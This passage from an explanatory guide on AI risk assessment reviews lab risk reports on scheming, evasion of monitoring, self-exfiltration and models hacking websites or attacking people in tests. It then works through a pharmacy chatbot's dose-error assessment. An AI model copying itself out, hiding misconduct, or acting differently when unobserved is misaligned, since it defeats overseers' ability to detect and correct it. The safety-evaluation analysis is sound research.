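| Control over the model | Copying itself to outside computers; running unnoticed inside the company |
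| Other organisations | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

For these pathways, Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from two kinds it might have missed: *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear in a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in some. The risk from each kind is the product of its probability, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. The walk-through extracts these ratings:

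| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if present | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Many of the low ratings depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models probably can't secretly evade the checks the company relies on. Its evidence is that in tests the models are bad at hiding their reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. If the claim is true, the lack of observed sabotage is good evidence that there has been none; otherwise it means very little. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail along with this one.

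Anthropic argues that it would prevent most of the harm because a model would have to try many times, some attempts would happen where the company was watching, and the company would notice at least one and act. Suppose a model needs 20 attempts and each has a 20% chance of discovery. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.8^20, or about 1%. But a model that could tell when nobody was watching might make all 20 attempts then, and the chance of missing them all would be far higher than 1%.

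The pathway in which a model copies itself to outside computers is harder to judge, because the company might not be able to undo the damage. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect the copying and limit the harm before it became catastrophic. Mowshowitz is unconvinced on both points. He sees no reason to presume a mild outcome if the model that copied itself were Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

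For the remaining risks, Anthropic argues that it has considered enough pathways, and that few people would have both the skill and the motive to make a model misaligned on purpose. The LessWrong walk-through calls both arguments unsatisfying and describes the first as essentially a best effort to think of pathways. Mowshowitz adds that a company can't rule out unexpected dangers by dealing with eight it has already thought about.

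The claims together imply that the covered risk is "very low", the rating Anthropic chose in February, but Anthropic now rates it "low" because of its uncertainty. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may be better at hiding misconduct than they seem. It also acknowledges that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people.

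Mowshowitz agrees that "low" is more defensible than "very low", but he doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct. In one of its own tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Such a long failure to notice weakens an argument that relies on noticing problems, but it doesn't refute the whole argument, because nobody was trying to hide the access.

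### METR's finding on the speed of research

Anthropic's section on automated research depended on a single threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI helped. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The public version of the report said that progress had accelerated, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

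METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it understated how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

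In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it doubted the verdict on capability, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning. A reader who saw only one of these judgments would have come away with the wrong impression.

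METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the result as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below two.

### What reviewers found in Google DeepMind's safety case

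METR checked figures and wording, while another group of reviewers checked a whole argument with almost no inside information. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer doesn't share. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that tests indicated Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

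*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people, who each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly enough to criticise. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

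The reviewers then drew up their own pathways to harm, without starting from DeepMind's, and found two broad types. A model might cause the harm directly, or it might first weaken the company's defences, which a later model could exploit. The second can happen without any bad intention, because employees who rely too much on AI may become less careful. The reviewers also concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm.

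These pathways led them to question whether stealth was necessary. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one change passed through ordinary checks into an important system without anyone trying to hide it. A misaligned model with the same access might need only one such change to cause harm.

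Only the first example is strong, since Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that very few of the many software changes companies release do this much damage, so a model without stealth would need luck or many attempts to cause severe harm. But DeepMind's argument required that people under normal oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, and one good counterexample defeats that. The reviewers found no worked examples or case studies supporting the claim, only a short analogy with human employees.

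The reviewers also noticed that the safety case had no clear end date. Its argument depends on the model's inability to understand its situation well, which the developer is working to remove because models that understand their situation better are more useful. The reviewers recommend that a safety case include the observations that would make it invalid.

As part of their method, two of them tried to calculate how strongly the test results supported each claim. They found the discussion valuable but the numbers of little direct use. Drawing up separate pathways helped more, probably because it made them think about the harm before they had accepted the developer's account of it.

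### Who should check the decision

An outside assessor may not be independent of the developer that hires it. The developer can choose a lenient assessor, and an assessor it pays may be lenient in the hope of getting more work. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warned that private companies that evaluate language models can have financial conflicts of interest, and may produce biased evaluations even when they act in good faith.

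Removing the payment solves only part of the problem, because assessors may still depend on the company for information and for permission to publish. In September 2026 METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Even so, an assessor who needs a company's permission may avoid the criticism most likely to make the company refuse it.

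Outside assessors have still had some effect. METR reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published the review in May 2026 and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report (METR, 2026).

Another difficulty is that outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before release, when it was almost finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can already do damage inside the company developing it. Such tests could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site during an evaluation. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model.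 Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument.

Anthropic began giving METR much closer access in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes in its definition of independence that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, says that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model designs. METR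 may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can publish a critical report but can't stop a release.

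Readers also have to trust conclusions they can't check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers advance faster, which may be a good reason. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which gives readers some idea of how much is missing.

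OpenAI then reached agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible choices but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Close access to one company doesn't help a hospital compare several. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a broader approach, assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal for independent testing of AI, cites Euro NCAP, which has given car buyers crash ratings from standardised tests since 1997, with carmakers taking part voluntarily. A crash test is much easier to standardise than a judgement about misalignment, but Euro NCAP suggests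 that companies may accept a common test once customers pay attention to the results.

The pharmacy can't expect METR to send six people, but it could ask a hospital pharmacist with no stake in the chatbot to write down how a child might come to harm before reading the pharmacy's assessment. It should agree on any fee beforehand and promise to keep the pharmacist's objections in the record even if it launches the chatbot.

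## A first assessment worked from start to finish

A pharmacy chain wants to use a new general-purpose model for the chat on its website. At the planning meeting, someone says, "It could give a wrong dose." To find out how much that matters, the chain has to take this one harm statement through every stage of an assessment. All the pharmacy's figures are invented and replace those in the earlier examples, which each illustrated a single step.

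### What to have before starting

The pharmacy needs six things before anyone types a test question.

| What it needs | The pharmacy's version |
|---|---|
| A written deployment context | Adults in the UK who ask in English about non-prescription medicines. A search tool fetches product leaflets. The chatbot has no memory and can't place orders |
| People who know the domain | Two pharmacists who don't work on the chatbot |
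| Access to the system as customers will use it | A private copy of the chat window with the final model, system prompt, search tool and filters |
| A list of harms to draw on | The 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, and a year of the chain's own complaints |
| A criterion fixed before testing | No launch if the upper end of the estimate is above 0.25 serious harms a year |
| A log | A dated file of versions, questions, answers, grades, decisions and objections |

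The restrictions in the first row make the assessment much smaller, because each one removes something the team would otherwise have to test. *Singapore’s NUH is transforming medication counselling with the AI-powered MedBot* reports that a hospital also plans to start small, extending its counselling tool first to pharmacies that often dispense simple, low-risk medicines. But restrictions can also cause harm. A customer who writes in Polish, for example, will have to phone, and the pharmacy should enter that in its risk register as a separate harm.

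"Serious harm" here means at least one night in hospital. The chain's superintendent pharmacist, who is legally responsible for how it handles medicines, set the limit of 0.25 a year, or one case every four years. She estimates that customers who rely on the leaflet alone suffer about 0.3 serious harms for every 10,000 questions they look up, and she wants the chatbot to do better than that.

The pharmacy should also find out whether the law treats its chatbot as a medical device, because a voluntary assessment won't be enough if it does. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has been working out how to regulate AI of this kind. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven case studies from a trial that ended in May 2026, but it isn't formal guidance.

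### Starter materials from public bodies

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a free, voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is probably the most complete starting point. It deals with finished applications, so it suits the pharmacy better than a guide to testing models alone. An assessor chooses the relevant risks and sets thresholds, tests the application's outputs and then its components, and compares the results with the thresholds. The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy (such as a wrong dose), biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

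The kit gives practical advice on details such as how to choose questions and graders. It also notes that an application can affect people who don't use it, which would remind the pharmacy to consider the child as well as the parent. But IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds, and the procedure ends with a comparison of scores and doesn't estimate how many people would be harmed.

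A chatbot that could place orders would need more than this. In October 2026 IMDA launched a second kit, for AI agents. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026), the new kit also covers the tools an agent uses, the decisions it makes along the way and whether it stays within its permissions. IMDA named its first five accredited testing companies on the same day, so a pharmacy in Singapore without technical staff could hire one.

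IMDA's subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains Moonshot, a free program for running the tests. According to the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user picks a risk and a number of prompts, a language model can judge the answers, and the program gives a grade from A to E. The grade is quick to read, but the pharmacy can't compare a letter grade with the limit of 0.25 serious harms a year.

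The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is a free toolkit for programmers. The tester supplies questions and a way of scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and logs every exchange. It comes with many ready-made evaluations, most of which test general or dangerous abilities. It is a good choice for the pharmacy's log, but someone has to write the code, and it doesn't help identify which harms matter to a pharmacy. The NIST playbook contains no tests, but it suggests actions and documents for each outcome in NIST's framework, such as recording who could be affected.

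Forms for recording an assessment also exist. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tried a draft impact assessment form in 21 government agencies. The agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that participants called the questions clear in about 70% of survey responses but found gaps in the sections on risk assessment and legal review.

The pharmacy could sensibly follow the procedure in IMDA's kit and run the tests in Inspect. It will still have to write the dose questions itself, because no public benchmark covers its leaflets.

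### How long real assessments take

Some of the best public evidence on how much time and work testing takes comes from a pilot in early 2025, in which outside specialists tested applications from 17 organisations. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) says that many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used a few hundred test cases.

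Two of the applications resembled the pharmacy's. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) describes tests of a public chatbot that answers health questions in Singapore, and the foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) describes tests of an insurer's chatbot that gives road safety advice.

| Application | Size of the test | Time | Direct costs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot | About 1,200 cases | About 4 weeks | $220.80 for cloud computing |
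| Road safety chatbot | 160,000 queries | 8 hours for the insurer, 38 for the testers | Under £1,000 in fees for commercial models |

These costs leave out salaries, and the road safety testers also ran open models on computers they already had. Even so, the second row shows that asking a chatbot questions is cheap. Deciding whether the answers are right takes time. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each answer needs ten hours for 300 answers and a hundred hours for 3,000. The road safety testers left nearly all the grading to language models and checked those models against human judgement.

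In 13 of the 17 cases, participants had trouble finding or producing suitable test data. Some also needed more of their experts' time than they could easily get. The pharmacy should therefore book its pharmacists first.

The foundation didn't ask to see the test results, so we can learn from the pilot what testing requires, but not whether it made the products safer. The scheme has continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, including a hospital chatbot that junior doctors can ask about doses, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. These tests can last up to three months, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) notes that taking part doesn't give a product regulatory approval.

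### Filling in the card and drawing the pathway

The pharmacists fill in a risk card for one dosing mistake they have seen people make. UK pharmacies sell liquid paracetamol for children in two common strengths, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml. A four-year-old's dose is 10 ml of the weaker liquid, which contains 240 mg. The same volume of the stronger liquid contains 500 mg.

| Field | The pharmacy's entry |
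|---|---|
| Title | Dose above the leaflet's maximum |
| Description | The chatbot states a dose that is too high for the person's age or for the product. Young children are most at risk |
| Categorisation | False or misleading information |
| Harm types | Child or other patient: physical injury. Pharmacy: legal |
| Harm references | The leaflet's warning that too much paracetamol can damage the liver |
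| Actions required for harm | The customer believes the answer, doesn't check the packet, and gives or takes the dose, usually more than once |
| Sample prompt and output | A parent asks how much of the stronger liquid to give a four-year-old, and the chatbot recommends 10 ml |
| Notes | Doses that are too low need a card of their own |

The actions required for harm make up most of the pathway: a customer asks for a dose, the chatbot states a dangerous one, the customer acts on it without checking, and the dose does serious harm. The pharmacy needs a number for each event. It already has the first, because customers asked the old chatbot 10,000 dose questions last year, and it will get the second from the test.

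### Choosing the questions and the graders

The team draws 300 questions at random from last year's 10,000 and removes the customers' names. Because the sample is random, the share of wrong answers in the test estimates the share in real use, as long as customers keep asking the same kinds of question. They may not, because a better chatbot could attract longer and more complicated questions.

The pharmacists also write 50 hard questions. In one, a grandmother has two children to treat and only one bottle. In another, a father gave a dose two hours ago but isn't sure which medicine it was. The team keeps these results separate from the other 300, because including them would exaggerate the error rate. The health chatbot's testers likewise found that artificial prompts designed to break the chatbot were useful for stress testing but often didn't resemble what real users wrote.

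Each of the 300 questions should concern a different situation. Testers often create extra questions by changing details of existing ones. RTTNews' *Independent review raises safety concerns over ChatGPT Health feature* describes a study that presented 60 medical cases in 16 versions each, producing 960 responses. This is a good way to test whether a detail such as the patient's gender changes the advice. But if a chatbot tends to get all the versions of a case right or all of them wrong, 960 responses would measure its overall error rate only slightly more precisely than 60 would.

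Next, the pharmacists define two kinds of failure. An answer is *dangerous* if it states a single or daily dose above the leaflet's maximum for that age and product, or recommends a medicine that the leaflet says not to give at that age. An answer is a *needless refusal* if it gives no dose even though the leaflet has one and the customer provided the necessary details. The pharmacy will accept a needless refusal rate of at most 5%. It counts the two failures separately because they need different fixes. The road safety testers found that many apparent errors in their accuracy scores were refusals.

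Two pharmacists grade all 300 answers without seeing each other's grades, which takes about 20 hours of work in total, and a third settles any disagreements. A language model would be faster, and testers used one as a judge for 14 of the 17 applications in the Singapore pilot, usually with people checking its work. But dangerous answers are rare, so even a good judge could flag more safe answers than dangerous ones. This test has only three dangerous answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of the safe answers would flag about six of them.

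Errors that the judge misses are worse, and harder to notice. The pharmacy could test the judge by giving it 100 answers that the pharmacists had deliberately made dangerous. For the present test, though, the pharmacy can spare 20 hours of pharmacists' time.

### From three errors to an estimate

The chatbot gives 3 dangerous answers out of 300, or 1%, and 12 needless refusals, or 4%. All three dangerous answers confuse the two strengths of paracetamol.

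The pharmacy's chatbot scored 99%, which is very good by some common standards. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, although it uses prompts meant to provoke bad answers, so its pass mark isn't directly comparable. If the pharmacists had rated the three dangerous answers 1 out of 5 and all the others 5, the average would have been 4.96. The health chatbot's testers warned that a score of 4.9 out of 5 could hide critical risks. Under IMDA's kit, a single failure involving harmful specialised advice needs investigation, whatever the overall score.

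The pharmacy multiplies its four numbers along the pathway.

| Event | Input | Cases a year | Source of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a dose | 10,000 | 10,000 | Last year's chat records |
| The chatbot states a dangerous dose | 1% | 100 | The test |
| The customer acts on it without checking | 10% | 10 | A guess |
| The dose does serious harm | 2% | 0.2 | A guess by the pharmacists |

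The result is 0.2 serious harms a year, or one every five years. But a different 300 questions might have produced one dangerous answer or six. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which is about 0.2% to 2.9% for three dangerous answers in 300. If the true rate were below that range, the chance of getting three or more dangerous answers would have been less than 2.5%, and if it were above the range, the chance of getting three or fewer would also have been less than 2.5%. With the other inputs unchanged, the interval gives between about 0.04 and 0.6 serious harms a year.

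The pharmacy doesn't launch, because the upper end of the estimate, 0.6, is more than twice its limit of 0.25. A manager with a launch date may point out that the middle estimate of 0.2 is below the limit, but the criterion applies to the upper end.

That range also leaves out the uncertainty in the two guesses. If 5% of customers acted without checking and 1% of them came to serious harm, the estimate would be 0.05 a year. With 30% and 5%, it would be 1.5. This thirtyfold difference is larger than the roughly fourteenfold difference from the test result, so after the first test, the pharmacy would learn more by finding out what customers do with the answers than by asking the chatbot another thousand questions.

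### A safeguard and a second test

First the team looks for the cause of the three errors. IMDA recommends testing an application's components when its outputs are disappointing, and in the Singapore pilot the testers of a hospital's report summariser did this well. They checked the facts the model had extracted from patients' records, then used ordinary software to work out which recommendation should follow from those facts. The pharmacy inspects its own system the same way and finds that the search tool twice fetched the leaflet for the wrong strength, and that the model once misread the right leaflet.

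The team decides that the model should no longer write doses. It will identify the product and the child's age, and ask for whichever is missing. Ordinary software will then look up the dose in a table that the pharmacists have checked. GovInsider's *What happens when you give frontline workers a government AI platform* describes a similar arrangement for nurses at a children's hospital in Singapore, where a chatbot answers questions about procedures and a separate calculator takes a child's weight and shows excessive doses in red. The pharmacy's safeguard can still fail if the model picks the wrong product, so it needs a test as well.

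The second test uses 300 new questions, because a perfect score on the old ones would mainly show that the team had fixed three faults it already knew about. This time the model gives no dangerous answers and nine needless refusals.

No errors in 300 doesn't mean an error rate of zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely, so the pharmacy can be about 95% confident that the rate is no more than 1%. Statisticians call the general version of this the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

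| Answers without a dangerous error | The error rate could still be | Serious harms a year could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 |

The upper estimate is now 0.2 a year, just within the limit. (The slightly stricter method used to calculate the interval for three errors would give 0.24, which leads to the same decision.) A single dangerous answer in the second test would have raised the upper estimate to about 0.37, and the chatbot would have failed again.

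Many real tests of medical AI are too small to put a tight bound on the error rate. Apolitical's *An exploratory case study of vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring* describes a tool for adjusting doses of an antibiotic, which its developers evaluated on 30 cases. Even if all 30 answers had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as 10%. Singapore General Hospital's *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments* reports about 98% accuracy in 240 interactions. If five of the 240 answers were wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.8%. Both tests were reasonable first steps, especially as doctors have the training to question what such tools recommend, whereas a parent with a feverish child probably doesn't.

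The official guidance can mislead here too. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That may be enough to find common faults, but even if all 200 answers are free of errors, the true error rate could still be 1.5%, which is too high for the pharmacy.

The kit also wrongly states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, a figure that comes from a testing company's guest article in the pilot report. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

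### How another baseline would change the decision

The superintendent's limit depends on her comparison with the leaflet, but many customers might otherwise phone a pharmacist. Pharmacists make fewer mistakes, but hardly anyone checks their advice.

| How customers get the dose | Dangerous doses they act on, per 10,000 questions | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| From the leaflet alone | 15 | 0.3 |
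| From the chatbot, as first tested | 10 | 0.2 |
| From a pharmacist on the phone | 5 | 0.1 |

Even without the safeguard, the chatbot looks better than the leaflet and worse than the phone line. On these estimates, it would prevent one serious harm every ten years if customers would otherwise have used the leaflet, and cause one if they would otherwise have phoned. The pharmacy could ask customers which they would have done. But the test alone couldn't confirm either comparison, because the chatbot's range of 0.04 to 0.6 includes the figures for both the leaflet and the phone line.

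If most customers would otherwise have phoned, the superintendent should set a stricter limit, perhaps 0.1. The second test would then be too small to justify a launch, even though it found no dangerous answers. The pharmacy would need to test about 600 answers and find none dangerous, or add a second safeguard. If the chatbot answered only when the phone line was closed, the leaflet would be the fairer comparison.

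She should choose the baseline before she sees the results, for the same reason she sets the limit first. IMDA allows organisations to refine a threshold after testing, but only with evidence and a written justification. The pharmacy's log should include the old limit, the new one, the date and the name of the person who changed it.

### Launching, monitoring and assessing again

The pharmacy decides to launch with the safeguard, and a pharmacist will read each of the first 3,000 dose answers on the day the chatbot gives it. That takes about 100 hours over three and a half months. If none of the 3,000 is dangerous, the upper bound on the error rate falls to 0.1%, and the upper estimate to 0.02 serious harms a year. The pharmacy could have got the same bound from 3,000 test questions before launch. The advantage of live answers is that they come from real customers using the new chatbot, but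 a mistake could hurt somebody before the pharmacist sees it. The launch is defensible only because the second test had already brought the estimate within the limit.

The pharmacy should monitor the chatbot by counting dangerous answers rather than waiting for reports of injuries, because dangerous answers are about 500 times as common as serious harms in this example. At 0.2 serious harms a year, there is an 82% chance that a year passes without any. Even at 0.6, more than half of all years would have none.

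It should also replace its weakest guess with a survey asking customers whether they checked the dose before giving it. Some will say they checked when they didn't. The survey has to be fairly large, because if 30 out of 300 customers admitted they hadn't checked, the true share could still be anywhere from about 7% to 14%.

The arithmetic shows when the decision would stop being valid. The upper estimate of 0.2 is four fifths of the limit, so an increase of more than a quarter in any one input would take it over. The pharmacy writes the following triggers for a new assessment into its log:

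- Customers ask more than 12,500 dose questions a year, or the survey suggests that more than 12.5% act without checking.
- The supplier changes the model, or the pharmacy changes the system prompt, the search tool or the dose software.
- The chatbot gets a new language, prescription medicines, a memory or the ability to place orders.
- A pharmacist finds a dangerous answer in live use.

On the last trigger, the pharmacy stops giving doses for that product at once, without waiting for the paperwork, then tries to reach the customer and looks for the cause. A new leaflet for one product needs only a few questions about that product. IMDA similarly recommends a small, targeted set of questions for scheduled reviews and a repeat of the original tests after a significant change. The pharmacy should also ask its supplier for a version of the model that won't change, or at least for notice of updates,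 because it may otherwise learn of an update, the second trigger, from its customers.

Someone who repeats the assessment may get a different answer. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the Singapore pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome. But another pharmacist could replace the 2% in this log with a figure she trusts more and see within a minute whether the decision still holds.

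### What this procedure can't cover

The method works for wrong doses because they are common enough to count, but it doesn't work for rare catastrophes. By the rule of three, showing that something happens in fewer than one conversation in a million takes three million conversations in which it doesn't happen, and they would have to resemble the ones in which it could. A random sample of a pharmacy's customers is unlikely to include anyone trying to make a nerve agent. For harms like that, assessors have to rely on capability evaluations, risk models and expert judgement, despite their weaknesses.

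An assessment of one product can also miss harms spread across society. Suppose a thousand pharmacy chains use the same model, and each correctly estimates 0.2 serious harms a year. Each is within its limit, but together they cause 200 a year. If the model has a fault, it may appear in all the chains in the same week, and each will see at most one or two cases. Other effects would never be logged. For instance, if people got out of the habit of talking to a pharmacist, some illnesses that the pharmacist would have spotted might go unnoticed. Only someone who can see many deployments, such as a regulator or the model's developer, can look for such patterns.

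The developer's problem is different because its model has no fixed use. The pharmacy could draw a random sample of dose questions from its records. A developer could randomly sample 300 conversations with its previous model, but it might find only two about medicines and perhaps none about children's doses. It would have to divide the model's uses into groups and assess each one. Each group would need its own experts, definition of failure and guesses about what people do with the answers. The ChatGPT Health study did part of this for one group, people asking how urgently they need medical care. In more than half of the cases that needed immediate hospital care, the chatbot recommended something less urgent. Even after many such studies, a developer could have missed the use that turns out to matter most.
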